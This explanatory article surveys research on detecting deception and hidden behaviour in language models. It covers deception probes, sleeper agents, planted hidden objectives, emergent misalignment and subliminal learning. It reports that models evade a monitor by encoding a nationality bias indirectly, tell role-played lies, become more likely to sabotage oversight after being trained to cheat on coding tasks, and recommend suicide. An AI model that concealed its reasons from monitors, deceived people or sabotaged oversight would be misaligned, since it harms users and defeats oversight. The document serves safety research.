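They borrow a comparison from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door open, with no idea of what its owner believes. A poker player, however, bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. Only the poker player's behaviour is strategic deception, but all four could look deceptive to someone assigning labels.

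The same ambiguity arises with language models. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications. Researchers rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of writing critically about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect the second explanation, but say that confirming it would take further investigation.

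Role-play causes another problem. Chatbots don't often deceive people spontaneously, so researchers put them in fictional situations that encourage it. MASK, an honesty test that the AI company xAI uses in its risk management framework, includes a scenario in which a secret service agent hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it what job the writer of such a prompt probably had, it often answered AI safety researcher or engineer.

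Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used a similar scenario, in which the model plays a trading bot that can trade on inside information and then has to report to its boss. If the model treats the scenario as fiction, the transcript may contain a character's lie but no attempt to deceive a real person.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had accepted the claim, it would be a mistake to label its answers as lies. By contrast, when they told Gemini to stop role-playing after a MASK scenario, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

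These problems make high accuracy hard to interpret. A probe trained on role-played lies could score well on new role-played lies by detecting fiction, much as a probe for horses can score well by detecting pasture. To rule this out, researchers would need examples of real strategic deception, which they lack.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem:

- **Use the model's written reasoning as the label.** Current models often write out a plan to deceive before carrying it out, which makes labelling easy. But a probe trained on these examples might only detect talk of deception, and any deception that the model didn't write about would carry the label "honest".
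- **Look for known falsehoods instead.** Lies are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says.
- **Train a model to deceive.** The training may produce only a reflex. Simple probes have caught "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears, but such a model may be responding to the phrase without trying to mislead anyone.
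- **Study agents at work.** An agent's actions can contradict its words, which is better evidence than two contradictory statements. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this approach, although unplanned behaviour usually has several possible explanations.

Despite these problems, a deception probe trained on simple lies might well detect strategic ones, as Smith and colleagues say. But they argue that nobody can currently test whether it does, and a company would want that evidence before it paused a product because of an alarm. Most of the problems also affect methods that don't look inside the model.

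Even with perfect labels, a probe would need something consistent to detect. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could recognise the pattern and prepare for it. Yet the program might have no internal feature for discovered attacks that a probe could find, because it arrived at each one separately by searching through possible moves. Smith and colleagues don't expect language models to work in quite this way, but their example shows that a real behaviour need not have an internal feature of its own.

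### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

Planting an unusual behaviour in a model partly avoids the labelling problem, because the trainers know what the auditors should find. A common method is to train the model on invented documents until it treats a false claim as true or acquires a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues used such documents in a 2025 study of hidden objectives.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The auditor is a language model that questions the target over several turns and then guesses the behaviour. Researchers can give the auditor different tools, some that only send prompts and others that read activations, and measure how much each one helps.

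Tools that read activations have not always helped. *Telling FIBS* cites a 2026 study in which they did not improve an auditing agent's performance. An agent may fail to use good evidence from a tool, which is one reason to test the two together.

The opposite result comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models after fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five positions:

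δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

They then converted the difference δ into the words it most resembled, and also added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". With the multiple of δ added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with advice on high-growth stocks.

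An auditing agent with this information identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and it was over 30 times better at identifying specific details. With a probe, the agent would have had to guess the right word in advance, but here the comparison produced the words.

Minder and colleagues regard this success partly as a warning. The examples used to train one of these models usually share a subject, and training seems to leave a constant trace of that subject even when the model processes unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training examples removed most of the trace. A behaviour that developed during long and varied training might therefore be much harder to identify this way. The method also needs a version of the model from before the change, which a developer would normally have but an outside auditor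 might not.

Fourteen planted behaviours are also a small sample for estimating how often a search succeeds. A method that finds only 81 per cent of such behaviours would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding all 14. Putting each behaviour in several similar models does not make the estimate more precise.

### A persona behind bad advice

Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, unexpectedly became broadly malicious after they fine-tuned it on computer code with security flaws, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, cars and several other subjects. When asked for ways to make quick money, the model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

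"Insecure code" describes the training examples, and "generally evil" describes the result, but neither explains how one led to the other. Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, looked for the connection with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million latents:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They kept the top 1,000.
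2. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations and measured how much misbehaviour this caused. They also checked that subtracting the direction reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.
3. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effects and read the texts that activated each one most.

The strongest was latent 10, which responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Amplifying it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain. Several other latents responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

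Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Training it to give bad advice about cars strengthened the characters who would give such advice, who also behave badly in other ways. Wang and colleagues also rewarded wrong answers from some separate reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. These models then sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona, which supports the explanation.

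People can understand the category "toxic persona", since its name uses ordinary words. But a team studying how flawed code affects a model would probably not have included villains in fiction on its list of concepts to look for. Once the search had produced the category, researchers could monitor it in other models.

Latent 10 looks promising for monitoring. Its rise separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the main comparison, although some of those misaligned models were also used to select it. The latent also rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples contained bad code or bad health advice. Measured misbehaviour was still zero at that share, and appeared only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

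Wang and colleagues treat the rise at 5 per cent as an early warning, but it could also be a false alarm, since those models passed the behavioural test. Another experiment gives better support for their view. A model trained to cheat on coding problems scored zero on the same test, yet latent 10 was more active in it. Other tests found that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The latent's activity was therefore a sign of a different kind of misbehaviour from the one it had been chosen for controlling.

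The search still depended on knowing that something was wrong. Wang and colleagues had test questions that brought out the bad behaviour and a grader that could recognise it. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning examples, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still came in the top 100, a list short enough for a person to read. However, the researchers already knew which latents mattered, and they don't know how anyone could test a latent's effect on misbehaviour without a way to measure the misbehaviour.

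They also call their case relatively straightforward, because the behaviour was obvious and the fine-tuning was short. Their latents don't fully explain the behaviour. Models trained on different bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and no single latent reproduced any model's full pattern.

### Preferences carried by numbers

In emergent misalignment, anyone who read the training examples could see that the advice was bad. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case in which the examples looked meaningless. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything other than numbers from the lists, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on them. The student often came to name owls as its favourite animal, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

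*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, illustrated here with an invented model. Suppose raising an activation *a* by 1 raises the score for "owl" by 2 and, by accident, the score for the number 87 by 0.2. Telling the teacher to love owls raises *a* by 1, so it writes 87 slightly more often. To match the teacher, the student has to raise its score for 87 by 0.2. If it does this by raising *a* by 1, its score for "owl" also rises by 2.

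Another model might have an accidental link between owls and 412 instead, so training it to write 87 would not affect its preference for owls. This fits the finding that the effect rarely passes between different models. In a real model, the link would involve small changes in the probabilities of many numbers.

Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and that training shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing the student's shift removed over half of the new preference. Removing the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the effect on students. For some animals, including raccoons and frogs, the direction couldn't change the original model's preferences, and students did not learn to love those animals from numbers.

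An auditor who could see only the numbers might not find the teacher's bias towards owls by running the original model on them and examining its activations. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested this method on 512 examples from a biased teacher and 512 from an unbiased one. Hadley and Gultepe had created the bias by adding an animal's direction to the teacher's activations. The difference between the original model's average activations on the two sets showed no sign of the animal.

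Gradients, which measure how the model's error on the numbers would change if its activations changed slightly, worked better. They contain information about how training on the numbers would change the model, whereas activations show how it processes them now. In Gemma 2B, the gradients pointed partly toward the right animal. The signal was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B and absent in both models when the teacher's bias came from a written instruction.

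Even the successful test was a template search, because Hadley and Gultepe compared the gradients with directions for animals that they had calculated beforehand. They say they would probably not have recognised the signal without the right directions. An auditor who suspected a political bias would have compared the gradients with the wrong directions and probably missed the signal.

Searching the student after training can work much better. Minder and colleagues' 33 models included one of Cloud and colleagues' students, a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on numbers. Comparing it with its original version produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Without needing a list of animals, the auditing agent correctly described the fine-tuning as favouring cats. But this was a single model, and Hadley and Gultepe got mostly unrelated words when they used a similar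 method on students whose teachers had received written instructions.

The preference passed on in subliminal learning, a love of owls, is easy to describe, so the effect doesn't show that networks have preferences people can't describe. People lack a description of how the preference passed from teacher to student. Hadley and Gultepe suspect that it passed largely through accidental connections in the weights, because adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the effect 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. If they are right, there may be no short explanation of why those particular numbers produce a love of owls, and a search for meaningful categories in the data would fail however many categories it tried.

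The effect is also fragile, which limits how much it shows about real training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. The "rank" of the addition limits how complicated it can be. When the researchers tried to pass on a preference for wolves, 1 per cent of answers mentioned wolves at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512, compared with 9 per cent before fine-tuning.

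The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training. It also usually disappeared when the standing instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. At rank 32, removing those instructions cut the wolf answers from 50 to 13 per cent. However, Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

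Researchers still disagree about the explanation. Blank and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to a single direction, even when the teacher's bias came from a written instruction, but Hadley and Gultepe found that a single direction trained on such a teacher's numbers passed on none of the bias. Results for Llama models also differ. Nief and colleagues didn't find the effect in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's Llama students named the target animal almost every time. Differences in models and training settings may explain some of these disagreements.

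### Does tractable work avoid the hard problem?

Some researchers in alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, think interpretability as a whole has a streetlight problem. They say interpretability researchers choose systems that are easy to study and look in them for things people already understand. They think the hard part of alignment will come when a system develops ideas that are new to humanity, and they expect today's methods to make easy progress at first but stop working then.

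One of these critics has suggested a harder test, in which a system with no explicit concept of probability learns gambling games and other tasks where probabilities matter. Researchers would have to notice from the system's internal workings that probabilistic reasoning was emerging in many places, before the system used it openly. The critic considers even this too easy, because the researchers would already understand probability. Some critics would therefore move money from interpretability to theory and to newcomers with independent approaches.

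The opposing view is that researchers should judge tools by how well they perform on concrete safety tasks. Barez and colleagues call this approach pragmatic and contrast it with an ambitious one that aims to understand a network's mechanisms completely. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a pragmatic argument about deception. They argue that if researchers can specify what a detector should find in current models, they have a useful target that is hard to fake, even if it falls short of strategic deception. The company's decision to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority after simpler methods beat them also fits this view.

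People who defend tractable work also point out that useful discoveries often begin with a simple experiment that has an unexpected result. Researchers discovered both emergent misalignment and subliminal learning by asking fine-tuned models ordinary questions, and searched inside the models afterwards. These cases support trying many simple experiments, but they give less support to the hope that internal searches will be the first to reveal an unfamiliar danger.

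The pragmatic standard is good for choosing between tools because researchers can test whether one method finds planted objectives more often than another. They have no agreed measure of progress towards complete understanding. But such a test needs a known answer, so it can only measure how well a method finds things that someone was able to specify. The critics are right about that limit, though their own proposals are harder to check, because a theory about ideas that no system has had yet makes few predictions that anyone can test today.

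### Human definitions of harm

Every safety audit needs some human categories. "Deceptive" and "harmful" describe what a system does to people, so an auditor with a complete list of a network's operations would still need a definition of harm to identify the harmful ones.

More specific definitions can also improve a search. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 deception probes and found that the best single probe improved the average AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception on a human-written list improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results, but experiments on artificial data suggest that knowing the type in advance often helps.

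People can define harm without specifying what it looks like inside the network. Wang and colleagues defined misalignment as showing malicious intent towards people or promoting illegal or unethical acts, then searched millions of unnamed latents for those that produced this behaviour. An auditor searching only for a "malice" feature might have missed that latents related to sarcasm contributed to it.

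A broad definition can also catch behaviour that nobody listed. When Wang and colleagues ran their test questions on an internal version of GPT-4o without safety training, it scored 7 per cent for misalignment before they had trained it on any bad advice. This was partly because the model recommended suicide to vulnerable users who had not mentioned it, a fault the researchers hadn't known about. The test caught this because the definition covered harm to people in general and one of the questions happened to come from someone in distress.
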